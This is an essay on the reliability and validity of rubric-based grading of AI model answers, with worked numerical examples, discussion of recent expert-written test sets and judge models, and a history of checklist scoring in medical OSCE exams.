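Underrepresentation lowers the correlation further. Suppose $T$ reflects only one facet of the construct, such as knowledge of drug interactions, instead of the whole construct as assumed so far, and that this facet correlates 0.8 with the soundness of the advice. If the rest of the score is unrelated to soundness, the rubric's correlation with the construct falls from 0.63 to 0.8 × 0.63, or about 0.51. Its reliability stays at 0.90 because the graders agree about the facet as much as before.

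The shares also depend on which answers people compare. Lee and Harris point out that reliability coefficients are sensitive to the group of test-takers. Suppose the rubric's shares came from a mix of weak and strong models, and a developer now applies it to a few leading models that give almost equally sound advice. If the construct variance shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10 while formatting varies as much as before, the total variance is 0.70. Reliability falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, but the correlation with soundness falls from 0.63 to 0.38. A rubric that separates good models from bad ones can therefore rank the leading models poorly, with a drop in agreement that few people would notice.

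### What counts as repeating the grading?

The same set of scores can have different reliabilities, depending on what changes between one grading and the next. Lee and Harris write that no definition of a replication is universally right, and that investigators must choose one that fits their use of the scores. Someone who relies on a coefficient from a single session, for example, will overestimate how consistent the scores would be on another day with other questions.

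Suppose 0.20 of the holistic rating's 0.35 error share comes from graders' stable personal tastes, such as a preference for short answers or a warm tone. When the same grader marks the answers again, those tastes affect the scores in the same way, so the two rounds correlate at 0.85. Scores from two graders with different tastes correlate at only 0.65. Similarly, running one judge model twice on the same answers can reveal its random variation but not its fixed preferences.

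Adding a new grader won't reveal preferences that all graders share. Lee and Harris note that construct-irrelevant variance, including systematic bias in raters, rarely plays a role in estimating reliability under the two older theories they cover. They also discuss item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a person's proficiency from their answers. If analysts include the variance of a systematic bias in a reliability coefficient for those estimates, it counts as part of the true variance and raises the coefficient.

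### Why low agreement is still a problem

The strongest reason to seek agreement among graders is that, in classical test theory, a score's correlation with the construct cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability.

The limit follows from the theory's definition of a true score, which is the average score that an answer would get over endless repetitions of the grading. Despite its name, a true score need not reflect the construct. If the graders all give a point for headings, so does the average. In the notation above, the true score is $T + I$. Lee and Harris show that, under the classical assumptions, reliability equals the squared correlation between observed scores and true scores. The score's correlation with the construct is therefore a product of two factors:

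$$\sqrt{t} = \sqrt{t+i} \times \sqrt{\frac{t}{t+i}}$$

The first factor is the square root of reliability. The second is the correlation between the true score and the construct. Since no correlation exceeds 1, the product cannot exceed the first factor. The factors are 0.81 and 0.92 for the holistic rating, and 0.95 and 0.67 for the rubric. The rubric therefore has a higher upper limit, but its actual correlation falls further below that limit than the holistic rating's does.

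If the holistic graders disagreed so much that their reliability was 0.30, a single rating could not correlate with soundness above 0.55, however accurate their average rating was. The rubric would then be the better choice for anyone who can use only one grader, even though it awards points for irrelevant features.

Greater agreement can make a score better or worse, depending on how a developer achieves it. Training that halved the holistic graders' error variance would have the same effect as adding a second grader, raising reliability from 0.65 to 0.79 and the correlation with soundness from 0.74 to 0.82. Replacing the holistic rating with the rubric raises reliability further, to 0.90, but lowers the correlation to 0.63, because the graders now agree about something other than soundness.

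### The attenuation paradox

In the example so far, irrelevant features reduce validity, but even when every item is relevant, a score can lose validity as its reliability rises. Jane Loevinger described this in 1954 as the attenuation paradox. As test designers choose items that correlate increasingly strongly with each other, reliability and validity first rise together, and then validity falls while reliability keeps rising. This is paradoxical because measurement error weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation, so one would expect less error always to mean more validity. Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* traces the discovery to Gulliksen's 1945 work.

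In an invented example, graders score six answers, with quality from 0 to 5, on two rubrics. Each rubric has five criteria worth one point each, and the graders make no errors. In the first rubric, the criteria differ in difficulty, so an answer of quality 1 meets only the easiest and an answer of quality 5 meets all five. In the second, the criteria are equally hard, and any answer of quality 3 or more meets all of them.

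| Quality of the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with criteria of different difficulty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Score with criteria of equal difficulty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Coefficient alpha, a common estimate of reliability based on how strongly a test's items correlate with each other, is 0.83 for the first rubric and 1 for the second. Alpha is below 1 for the first because an easy criterion and a hard one can't correlate perfectly. But the correlation with quality falls from 1 for the first rubric to 0.88 for the second, whose five criteria give no more information than one of them would. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* reports the same explanation from Tucker, that when items are equally difficult, only perfect scores and zeros remain.

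The paradox doesn't break the classical limit. The second rubric's ceiling is 1, and its correlation of 0.88 is below that.

Frederic Lord replied to Loevinger the same year in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954). He objected that the ordinary correlation coefficient is unsuitable here because it captures only straight-line relations. Using a coefficient that allows for curves, he found that the paradox still holds, but in a smaller region. He also thought that people greatly overestimated how often it occurs in actual achievement and aptitude tests. Rubric criteria usually differ in difficulty, so the extreme case in the table is unlikely in rubrics too. A developer could still move towards it by deleting every criterion that correlates weakly with the total score, since a weak correlation may just mean that only the best answers meet the criterion.

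### Can there be validity without reliability?

In a 1994 article, *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?*, the education researcher Pamela Moss argued that there can. According to *Theory Under Construction*, a book chapter on the theory of writing assessment, she worried that demands for reliability favour standardised tests over more complex assessments that often give more useful results. She proposed an alternative from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Experts would each read all the evidence, then discuss their readings and work towards a consensus, much as universities do when they hire staff and grant tenure.

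Moss later used teaching portfolios as an example. In a conventional assessment, readers score each entry without seeing the others or knowing anything else about the teacher. That keeps the scores independent, but a weak lesson plan may look different to someone who has also seen how the teacher rescued the lesson. Moss asked whether readers who know a candidate's work across several performances might reach a more valid and fairer decision. She wanted to add another way of justifying a judgment, not to overturn reliability.

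Her proposal seems to conflict with the classical limit, under which a score with zero reliability cannot correlate with anything. An invented example removes most of the conflict. Suppose sound medical advice consists of correct pharmacology and clear communication, in equal parts and uncorrelated across answers. A pharmacologist scores only the pharmacology and a nurse scores only the communication. For each grader, 60% of the variance in scores reflects the quality being judged and the rest is error. Their scores have zero correlation with each other, but the average of the two correlates with soundness at $\sqrt{0.60}$, or 0.77.

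The limit still holds if we repeat the grading properly, with a second pharmacologist and a second nurse. Their averages would correlate at 0.60 with the first pair's, and the square root of 0.60 is again 0.77. The zero correctly measured agreement between two graders, but it was the wrong estimate of how closely the panel's score would correlate with a second panel's.

The statistician Robert Mislevy made this kind of distinction in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (1994), his reply to Moss's question of whether there can be validity without reliability. He answers yes if reliability means only certain coefficients, such as correlations between raters, which suit some problems and not others, but no if it means the credibility of the evidence for the intended conclusion. People who uncritically accept observations that may be mistaken, unrepresentative or even fraudulent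 can reach a correct conclusion by luck, but he would not call it valid.

Mislevy's answer fits expert panels well, because the discussion that Moss recommends easily produces agreement that is hard to interpret. If one member points out that an answer has the direction of the drug interaction backwards, the others correct their scores and validity improves. But the most senior member might instead persuade the others to adopt her own mistaken view. If she were one of the holistic graders in the first table, the panel would agree perfectly and its score would correlate with soundness at 0.74, compared with 0.86 for four graders working independently. To tell the two cases apart, a second panel can judge the same answers independently, which would reveal a mistake that only the first panel made.

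Part of the dispute is about the word "reliability". In everyday English, reliable evidence is evidence one can trust, but a reliability coefficient measures only consistency. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, blamed inconsistent definitions of reliability for some unnecessary controversies and proposed a common one. In 2004, the same journal published two more articles on the question, a short one by Mislevy that reused his earlier title and one by Moss on the meaning and consequences of the term.

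Even if everyone agrees on the terms, richer evidence makes it harder for readers to reach acceptable agreement. *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment* (Schutz and Moss, 2004) calls this a central dilemma. Delandshere and Petrosky had met it in the 1990s while developing a certification procedure for teachers in the United States. According to *Theory Under Construction*, they had judges write interpretive summaries of each teacher's work, then built rubrics to turn the summaries into scores because the certification required numbers. They found the conversion "contrived, somewhat arbitrary, and overly reductionist". This is their opinion of their own procedure, and it doesn't show whether the summaries led to better certification decisions than the scores.

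Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998), in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, see a role for both standardised testing and judgment in context, and want judgment in context to have a greater role than in the past. Messick likewise does not treat the problem as a simple choice between validity and reliability. Complex tasks take so long that an assessment can include only a few, so assessors learn a lot about those tasks but have weaker grounds for conclusions about the construct as a whole. A developer with a fixed budget may learn more about each answer by having experts discuss ten at length than by scoring a thousand with a rubric, but less about how the model handles medical questions in general.

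### When holistic graders share a bias

The holistic rating did better in the first table because its graders shared little bias. If holistic graders all favor a confident tone or a long answer, the comparison can reverse. The next table, again with illustrative figures, keeps the holistic error share at 0.35 and moves variance from the construct share to the shared irrelevant share.

| Grading method | $t$ | $i$ | Reliability, one grader | Correlation, one grader | Correlation, four graders | Correlation, very many graders |
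|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic, little shared bias | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Holistic, moderate shared bias | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Holistic, strong shared bias | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Checkable rubric | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

With moderate shared bias, the rubric is better than holistic grading when there is one grader but worse when there are four. With strong shared bias, the rubric is better however many holistic graders a developer hires. All three holistic versions have a reliability of 0.65, so a developer can't tell from the graders' agreement which version they have.

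Graders share some biases only because of how the developer organises the grading. A mediocre answer looks worse after several excellent ones, as Sadler noted of essays. If all graders read the answers in the same order, they mark down the same mediocre answer, and the effect counts towards $i$. If each grader reads them in a different random order, the effect becomes part of $e$ and averages out across graders. Shuffling the answers separately for each grader therefore lowers reliability but brings the average of several graders' scores closer to the construct.

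## Why do rubric writers move towards criteria that are easy to check?

Most of the rules that rubric developers give their writers favour criteria that any two graders would mark the same way. Each rule has a sound reason, but several are easier to satisfy with a criterion about what an answer mentions than with one about the quality of its reasoning. The rules, grading set-ups and costs are documented, but their effect on what writers put into a rubric is mostly inferred, because a finished rubric doesn't show earlier drafts.

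The definition of a rubric already favors criteria that are easy to check. Chen and colleagues list four core properties of a rubric, including verifiability and decomposability. Verifiability means "independent and reproducible evaluation" of each criterion, and decomposability means dividing quality into units that don't depend on each other. Connected reasoning is hard to capture in such units because it shows only in how the parts of an answer fit together.

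### What four test sets require of a criterion

Four test sets from 2025 show how experts write rubrics at scale.

| Test set | Subject | Rubric writers | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Health conversations | Physicians | 48,562 |
| PRBench | Law and finance | 182 professionals | 19,356 |
| ProfBench | Physics, chemistry, finance, consulting | 38 specialists | 2,448 |
| ResearchRubrics | Research reports on varied topics | Experts | more than 2,500 |

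*Rubricon* (2026), which tests a way of generating rubrics automatically, describes HealthBench's rubrics as "physician-authored" and "importance-weighted". Akyürek and colleagues later used HealthBench's scoring formula for PRBench and modelled their judge's instructions on HealthBench's, and Wang and colleagues adopted its measure of agreement for ProfBench. Rubric writers may therefore favour yes-or-no criteria partly because they are imitating a format that works.

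PRBench has the most explicit rules for writing criteria. Each criterion must be atomic, covering "exactly one distinct aspect" of the answer; objective, so that "a majority of readers should agree" on whether an answer meets it; and self-contained, with everything a grader needs in its own wording. Under the same rules, the criteria together should cover every aspect of a perfect response, so a shallow rubric breaks them too.

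The rules about wording are probably easier to enforce than the one about coverage, because a program can flag a criterion that contains two conditions more easily than it can detect a consideration that the rubric leaves out. In PRBench, a second expert reviews and edits each rubric, and then an automated procedure checks that the criteria are "objective, self-contained, and easy-to-grade".

PRBench's criteria are also supposed "to always check the presence" of a good or bad feature. This rule guards against differences in score that come from how a criterion is worded. It excludes criteria that check for the absence of a feature, so a writer has to enter each fault as a criterion with a negative weight. Writers can still check more than whether an answer mentions something, because "applies the wrong state's law" also describes something present in an answer.

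For ProfBench, specialists wrote a justification for every criterion without help from language models, and a reviewer recommended keeping or improving each one. Reviewers judged that 41.4% of the criteria needed improvement at some stage. This figure shows that they took the job seriously, but it doesn't show how many of the changes made a criterion easier to mark.

Wang and colleagues class 62.9% of ProfBench's criteria as reasoning, 34.1% as extraction of information and 3.0% as style. Their sample reasoning criterion, for a memo on financing vaccines, begins "States that vaccines are one of the most successful" health investments. A grader can mark it by looking for that statement, whether or not the memo draws any conclusion from it. One sample can't show how common this is, but it shows that a criterion labelled "reasoning" can still check for a statement.

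Experts with enough time can write criteria that expose bad reasoning. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of human work, over an hour per criterion, on questions and criteria for AI agents that search the web and write reports. The criteria cover factual grounding, clarity and the soundness of the reasoning. The leading agents met fewer than 68% of them on average, mainly because they missed implicit context or reasoned poorly about what they had found.

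The teams check their judge models against human marks. A common measure is macro F1, which calculates a combined score for precision and recall for "met" and another for "unmet", then averages the two, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more frequent mark. In PRBench, macro F1 was 0.813 between the two experts and ranged from 0.765 to 0.802 for the judge models. Akyürek and colleagues note that their figures are higher than those reported for HealthBench.

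In ProfBench, human specialists reached a kappa of 0.912, but no judge model scored above 0.792. The scales differ, but in PRBench a macro F1 of 0.80 corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.60, so the gap in ProfBench looks real. One possible reason is that some criteria still rely on knowledge that every specialist has but the wording leaves out. Specialists can agree on whether an answer meets such a criterion, even though it can't be checked from the answer and the wording alone.

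### One criterion, from draft to final wording

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) gives six rules for rubric writers, with examples. One rule is that criteria must be self-contained, so a writer must put "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" instead of "Mentions the capital of Canada". Another is that a judge must be able to mark every criterion without searching for anything, so a criterion about naming a 2023 Nobel laureate in physics has to list all three.

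The warfarin example shows how such rules can change an expert's draft. Suppose the pharmacist wants the chatbot to give a monitoring plan that suits this patient. The wordings below are invented.

| Step | Wording |
|---|---|
| Draft | Gives a monitoring plan that suits this patient |
| Split into atomic criteria | Recommends INR monitoring |
| | Times the first test to fit the interaction |
| | Adapts the plan to the patient's own bleeding risk |
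| Timing criterion, made self-contained | States that the first INR test should take place within a week of starting the antibiotic |
| Risk criterion, made markable without outside knowledge | Mentions at least one of these: age over 65, previous bleeding, kidney disease |

The rules improve the timing criterion. An answer that puts the first test a month away now fails, and a grader with no medical training can see why, because the pharmacist has written the necessary knowledge into the criterion.

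The risk criterion gets worse because an answer can now earn the points by listing kidney disease for a patient with healthy kidneys, without changing the plan. If the patient's message mentions a bleed last year, the pharmacist could instead write "recommends an earlier test because of last year's bleed", which is checkable and fits the case. But writing such a criterion takes more thought than listing risk factors, and it is possible only if the message includes a detail like this.

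A real PRBench rubric on keeping a bank liquid under stress contains a similar list. It awards ten points, the maximum, for "at least 3 numerical early warning triggers", and gives several examples. The expert presumably wanted the bank to notice trouble in time, but a grader can count three triggers without knowing whether they would go off early enough.

The information a judge receives also limits what a writer can require. The ProfBench judge can't search the web or see the original question, which Wang and colleagues thought might confuse it. A writer therefore can't usefully include a criterion such as "responds to what the user actually asked". Withholding the question isn't necessary, since Abdoli and colleagues give it to their judges.

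### Criteria taken from a reference answer

Many rubric writers start from a reference answer. In the Arabic study, the experts built the positive criteria "directly from the SME [subject-matter expert] gold answer" before any of the tested models had answered. This keeps the rubric from being fitted to a particular model, and the same criteria can be used for every model tested later.

Rubric writers can easily take facts from a good answer, but the answer gives only one way to solve the problem. If the pharmacist's own answer recommends an INR test and never considers another antibiotic, the rubric will probably include the test but not the option of changing the antibiotic. This is an inference about how people work, and a careful writer can add alternatives from memory.

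Scholarly reviews can replace the gold answer. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA as having 21,400 questions from 75 research fields, with about 7.5 criteria per question. Some criteria come from published survey papers, some come from a model's own knowledge, and some check citations. The score is the share of criteria that an answer satisfies, which the paper describes as a measure of "structured answer completeness". That description is accurate, since a review article supplies many findings that an answer could report. The criteria also cover comparison and depth of discussion, so they are not all simple checks for facts.

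Reference answers written by a model may also favour that model. Wang and colleagues criticise DeepResearch Bench, an earlier test set, because Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the reference answers and the criteria. The same model then scored far higher than the others, with more than 48.5 of 50 points on each of the four dimensions. Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to bias, but without human rubrics for the same tasks, it is impossible to tell how much of it reflects better answers.

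*OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a method that uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one. A model writes criteria based on the differences between the two answers, and the developers keep only rubrics that reproduce the human preference. This filter offers some protection against shallow criteria because it compares a rubric with a human judgment of quality instead of with a second grader. However, a criterion that rewards length would still pass if people in the data tended to prefer longer answers.

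### What an agreement cut-off removes

Suppose a developer has a draft rubric with ten criteria. For five of them, graders check whether the output mentions something. Each of these has an importance of 2, and graders agree on 92% of the marks. The other five need judgment. Each has an importance of 4, and graders agree on 70% of the marks. The developer deletes every criterion with agreement below 80%.

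Two invented answers illustrate the effect on scores. The first meets all five mention criteria and none of the judgment criteria. The second meets three of the mention criteria and all five judgment criteria.

| | All ten criteria | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Total importance | 30 | 10 |
| Score of the first answer | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Score of the second answer | 0.87 | 0.60 |

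Mean agreement rises from 0.81 to 0.92, which looks like progress in any report on the rubric. But the remaining criteria carry only a third of the original importance, and the ranking of the two answers has reversed.

Raw agreement can even favour criteria that graders mark no better than chance. If 96% of answers meet a mention criterion, two graders who each marked 96% of answers as meeting it, chosen at random, would agree on about 92% of answers (0.96² + 0.04²), and Cohen's kappa would be roughly zero. If half of the answers meet a judgment criterion, 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40. The cut-off would then keep the mention criterion and delete the judgment criterion, even though graders do better than chance only on the judgment criterion.

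If graders disagree because the wording is vague, rewriting the criterion helps. If they disagree because the cases are hard, the developer can keep the criterion and average several graders' marks to reduce the error.

The cut-off in this example is invented. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a milder version that keeps every criterion but gives less weight to those where the judge model's verdicts are uncertain. They expect format checks to be clear-cut and criteria about tone or helpfulness to be harder to judge.

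Their method puts each criterion to the judge in six paraphrases and takes the majority mark. Let $s$ be the distance between the average of the six votes and that mark. A unanimous vote gives $s = 0$, and a vote of four to two gives $s = 1/3$. The method then compares $s$ with a reference collection of $N$ marks, about 2,000 in their experiments, for which the correct mark is known. For each of these, $s_i$ is the distance between the judge's average vote and the correct mark. Before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the weight of the criterion is

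$$w = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{N + 1}$$

where # stands for the number of reference marks that satisfy the condition. A unanimous vote always gets a weight of 1. If a fifth of the reference marks have a distance of 1/3 or more, a criterion with a four-to-two vote gets a weight of about 0.2. The importance that an expert assigned to the criterion plays no part in the formula.

This method improved results rather than doing the same damage as the cut-off. Pan and colleagues tested how often the rubric gave a higher score to the answer people preferred. Their method did better than equal weights with all three main judge models on all five test sets. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, accuracy rose from 0.633 to 0.698 on ResearchQA and from 0.625 to 0.759 on a hard part of RewardBench 2. Because the test used human preference and not agreement between graders, this is evidence that discounting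 uncertain marks can help. The improvement makes sense if the judge is often close to guessing on the criteria being discounted.

Their own illustration also shows a limit of discounting. A nervous user asks how to handle a job interview. People prefer a warm answer to a curt one, but the judge wrongly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone, so it wins by four criteria to three. Without the tone criterion, they would tie at three. Dropping the criterion removes the judge's mistake, but the score then no longer reflects the main reason people preferred the warm answer.

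### What a mark costs

A judge model can mark a checkable criterion very cheaply. Wang and colleagues compared judges on half of ProfBench's 7,347 marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $41.46, or about a cent per mark. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model they chose, did equally well on their overall measure for $0.70, or about a fiftieth of a cent per mark.

A judge model costs least to run when it outputs only yes or no, without reasoning first. Used this way, GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.798 on ProfBench's extraction criteria, 0.744 on reasoning and 0.658 on style. A developer who can afford only this kind of judge would get the most trustworthy marks from criteria about extracted facts, and so has a reason to write more of them. Whether developers do this is not documented.

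How easy a criterion is to check also depends on the judge. One of ProfBench's style criteria requires an answer to round all stock prices and equity values to two decimal places. Checking this takes no taste, but the judge has to go through every number. When Wang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b reason at length on style, physics and chemistry criteria and only briefly on the rest, its macro F1 on style was 0.808, and the run cost only $0.70. As reasoning gets cheaper, the cost of grading becomes a weaker reason to avoid harder criteria.

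Expert time remains expensive. In the Arabic study, an expert had to read every new model's answers and write negative criteria for the errors in them. This catches mistakes that nobody could have predicted, but the team can't test a new model without hiring the experts again. With a fixed list of checkable criteria, the team would pay the experts only once.

### Where judge models and experts diverge

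The Arabic study shows what can happen when criteria leave knowledge unstated. Abdoli and colleagues had native speakers write 103 rubrics, 53 on culture and 50 on language, for questions in Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Experts marked 302 answers from three models. Five judge models then marked the same answers, but no judge marked answers from a model made by its own company.

The experts labelled each criterion as explicit or implicit. One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes, which are nicknamed for their red and green colours. Ten of the eleven criteria for one answer are explicit, such as whether it gives the right nickname for the red note. The eleventh, "Uses authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing", carries 4 of the 37 positive points, and only someone who knows the dialect can mark it.

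The table gives the average distance between each judge's score and the expert's, in percentage points. The last column gives the average signed difference, where a positive number means the judge was more generous than the expert.

| Judge | Culture | Language | Generosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 8.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0 | 9.2 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 10.0 | +6.1 |
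| Qwen Plus | 13.3 | 11.5 | +6.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.4 | 10.6 | +2.0 |

All five judges were further from the experts on culture than on language. Abdoli and colleagues attribute the gap to implicit criteria, because judging culture requires imagining a native speaker's reaction, while many points of grammar can be checked against a known form. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because they compared subjects, not criteria, and both subjects mix explicit and implicit criteria. They leave the comparison by criterion to future work. Only one expert marked each answer, so the gap could also arise if experts are less consistent on culture.

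The generosity figures also call for caution, because some of the apparent leniency comes from the design. Experts wrote a negative criterion only for an error they had already found in that answer, so a judge that disagreed with the expert about such an error could only remove a penalty.

The team still advises writers to put the missing knowledge into the wording of an implicit cultural criterion, arguing that otherwise it can't be "fairly assessed by any judge". This is the most direct documented case of automatic grading shaping what experts write. The advice works well for a criterion about the nickname of a banknote. For one about natural phrasing, a writer could list some typical Iraqi expressions, but then an answer could earn the points by stuffing them in.

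### The case for checkable criteria

The same study contains a strong argument for criteria that leave graders little freedom. The experts sorted every error into one of six types. Relative to the number of answers, they recorded cultural misattribution about 117 times as often for Iraqi questions as for Egyptian ones, and ambiguous framing about 39 times as often. A reader could easily conclude that the models know far less about Iraq.

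But the Egyptian experts were also more lenient, writing fewer negative criteria and passing answers more readily. For invented facts, which Abdoli and colleagues consider the most objective type of error, the ratio was only 1.7. They take this as a sign that the graders' strictness may explain much of the larger gaps, though they can't separate its effect from differences in the models' knowledge. If they are right, the choice of grader affected the results much more where the experts had to use judgment than where they could check a fact.

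The team could spot the problem because the experts had recorded each error separately. If the experts had given one overall mark per answer, readers would have seen only that the models did worse on Iraqi questions. With checkable criteria, outsiders can do this kind of audit too, as the pharmacist could with the warfarin rubric.

Checkable criteria also make results easier to reproduce. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 as a judge three times, its macro F1 and its bias towards particular models varied by no more than 0.2%. Two teams that use the same judge and rubric can therefore expect nearly the same score, and could trace a larger difference to the answers or the set-up. Repeated runs can't reveal a judge's fixed preferences, but these can be small. Relative to human marks, ProfBench's best judges favoured any one of three companies' models over another's by at most about one percentage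 point.

The best evidence that checkable criteria can capture quality comes from comparing rubrics written by experts with rubrics written by models. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had stated a preference, selecting hard cases, including ones where the worse answer looks better on the surface. Experts then wrote atomic criteria based strictly on the instructions given to the models. The team found a "substantial capability gap" between these rubrics and those written by even the most advanced models.

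Pan and colleagues measured the gap with three judge models and equal weights. The judges picked the preferred answer in 78.0% to 80.3% of pairs with human-audited rubrics, but only 50.1% to 55.8% with model-written ones, where chance is 50%. The gap was much smaller on ResearchQA, at 60.9% to 63.3% with human-audited rubrics and 55.3% to 58.3% with model-written ones. RubricBench's selection of misleading pairs probably explains part of the difference, since a model that writes superficial criteria will do worst on pairs with misleading surface features.

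The human rubrics in RubricBench consist of small yes-or-no criteria, which a judge model applied. They predicted people's preferences well on pairs chosen to be difficult. So a checkable format doesn't by itself make a rubric shallow, provided the writer knows what matters in the task. About a fifth of the pairs still came out wrong. Some of those errors may come from qualities that nobody managed to put into a checkable criterion, but others may come from judging mistakes or from preferences on which people would disagree.

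## What happened when medical examiners replaced judgment with checklists?

In the 1970s, medical schools began to score students with checklists instead of examiners' overall impressions, largely because they wanted examiners to agree. Medical educators have since compared the two methods by giving the same tasks to students and experienced doctors, which can show whether scores rise with expertise as well as whether examiners agree.

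### Why medical schools adopted checklists

In the older clinical exam, a student examined one patient at length and several others briefly, and the result depended partly on which patients and examiners the student got. Gleeson, who helped design the exam that replaced it at the University of Dundee, calls this the "luck of the draw" in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (2026). He notes that John Stokes, a critic of the old exam, recommended checklists in 1974 "to improve reliability".

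In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), every student completes the same series of short tasks, called stations. *Evolutionary trends in radiology assessment* describes a typical exam as having 15 to 30 stations of three to six minutes each. At one station, a student might interview a standardized patient, an actor trained to present the same illness to every student. The examiner may tick off items on an agreed checklist, such as "asks about previous bleeding", give a global rating of how well the student did overall, or do both.

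Dundee used the OSCE for its surgery finals in June 1977, examining more than 100 students across 20 stations in one morning. Gleeson recalls that the response was positive overall, though some examiners felt the format restricted their freedom, and one complained that checklists amounted to "intellectual boredom".

The new format introduced checklists, but it also had all students see the same patients, see more of them and meet more examiners. If OSCE results were fairer than the old ones, the checklists were not necessarily the reason.

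### The experienced doctors who scored lowest

The best-known evidence against the checklists is *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), which compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 residents (doctors in specialty training) and 14 family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute psychiatric interviews with standardized patients. Examiners scored every interview with a yes-or-no checklist and a global rating that combined five 5-point scales.

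The family physicians got the highest ratings and the lowest checklist scores, below even the students. If experience makes doctors better at such interviews, the checklist put the groups in the wrong order. The ratings may also have been wrong, because examiners could have recognised the experienced doctors by their age or confident manner and rated them higher for it.

*Are rating scales really better than checklists* (Wood and Pugh, 2019), an earlier study by the same group, found a weaker version of the pattern. In an eight-station psychiatry exam, residents got higher ratings than clerks but similar checklist scores.

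The usual explanation is that experienced doctors have seen many patients with the same illness, so they recognise it early and ask only the questions that could change their minds. A less certain student works through the full list. Suppose a doctor suspects depression after two answers and goes straight to the risk of suicide, while a student first asks about sleep, appetite, weight and concentration. The student earns four points that the doctor misses. Wood and Pugh cite Hodges and McIlroy (2003), among others, for the criticism that checklists reward thoroughness and data-gathering, while ratings better capture higher-order skills such as clinical reasoning.

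A follow-up study gives this explanation only modest support. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, videotaped groups of the same three kinds and sizes, again in two 15-minute interviews, and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the family physicians'. The rest included empathic comments, information for the patient and summaries of what the patient had said, none of which earns credit on a checklist that only counts questions. But the only statistically significant difference between the groups was in how they used summaries over the course of the interview.

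The experts also asked many questions. All groups averaged more than one utterance every ten seconds, or over 90 per interview, so an expert whose utterances were 67% questions would have asked about 60 or more. That is enough to cover a 20-item checklist three times. If experts miss items, it is probably because of which questions they choose, not how many they ask. Hodges and colleagues wanted measures that also account for the order and organisation of questions, but concluded that the patterns of expertise they saw were too subtle for counting and classification.

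*Development and validation of clinical performance assessment in simulated medical emergencies* shows that the choice of checklist items can matter. Eleven experts and seven novices treated simulated patients, and the table lists some of the checklist items with the share of each group that completed each one.

| Item | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained the patient's medications | 64% | 0% |
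| Assessed neurological status | 91% | 57% |
| Obtained temperature | 45% | 71% |
| Assessed skin and exposure | 36% | 71% |

With so few people, the differences on any single item could be due to chance. But a checklist would favour experts if most of its items were like the first two, and novices if most were like the last two. The researchers dropped the last two from their final rubric, which is reasonable if taking a temperature adds little in these emergencies. However, a team that deletes every item on which novices do better can no longer use the experts' higher total as evidence that the checklist works.

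### Objectivity as a goal and as a technique

In *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity*, published years before the psychiatry studies, van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991) distinguished two ideas that people tend to confuse when they use the word "objective". Objectivity is the goal of keeping subjective influences out of a measurement. Objectification is a set of strategies for reducing measurement error, such as replacing an examiner's impression with a fixed list of items.

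*Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity* reviews studies that compared subjective and objectified methods and finds that objectified methods were not inherently more reliable. It also warns that these methods may lead examiners to test trivial content and may harm the way students study. A companion article with the same title, on validity and efficiency, concludes that examiners should choose a method by the purpose of the test and weigh the trade-offs each time, instead of preferring the objectified method because it sounds objective.

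*How not to put the O into an OSCE* (Wilkinson, 2018) describes an OSCE that Tim Wilkinson ran in New Zealand, where correlations between pairs of examiners at the same station ranged from 0.37 to 0.90. He assumed that more checklists would bring the examiners closer together. The correlations did not improve and may have got worse, and examiners complained that the checklists left them little time to watch the student. His team then turned the checklists into short notes on what to look for and let examiners give global ratings. Agreement improved. This is one organiser's recollection, and examiners may also have gained experience in the meantime, but it shows that a longer checklist can fail to improve agreement between examiners.

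Examiners can disagree even on yes-or-no items. In *Interobserver variability among faculty in evaluations of residents' clinical skills* (1999), emergency medicine teachers watched videotaped consultations. They reached 80% agreement on 74% of the checklist items for a patient with chest pain, but on only 45% for headache and 30% for abdominal pain. Overall, their marks varied about as much with the checklist as with a global rating.

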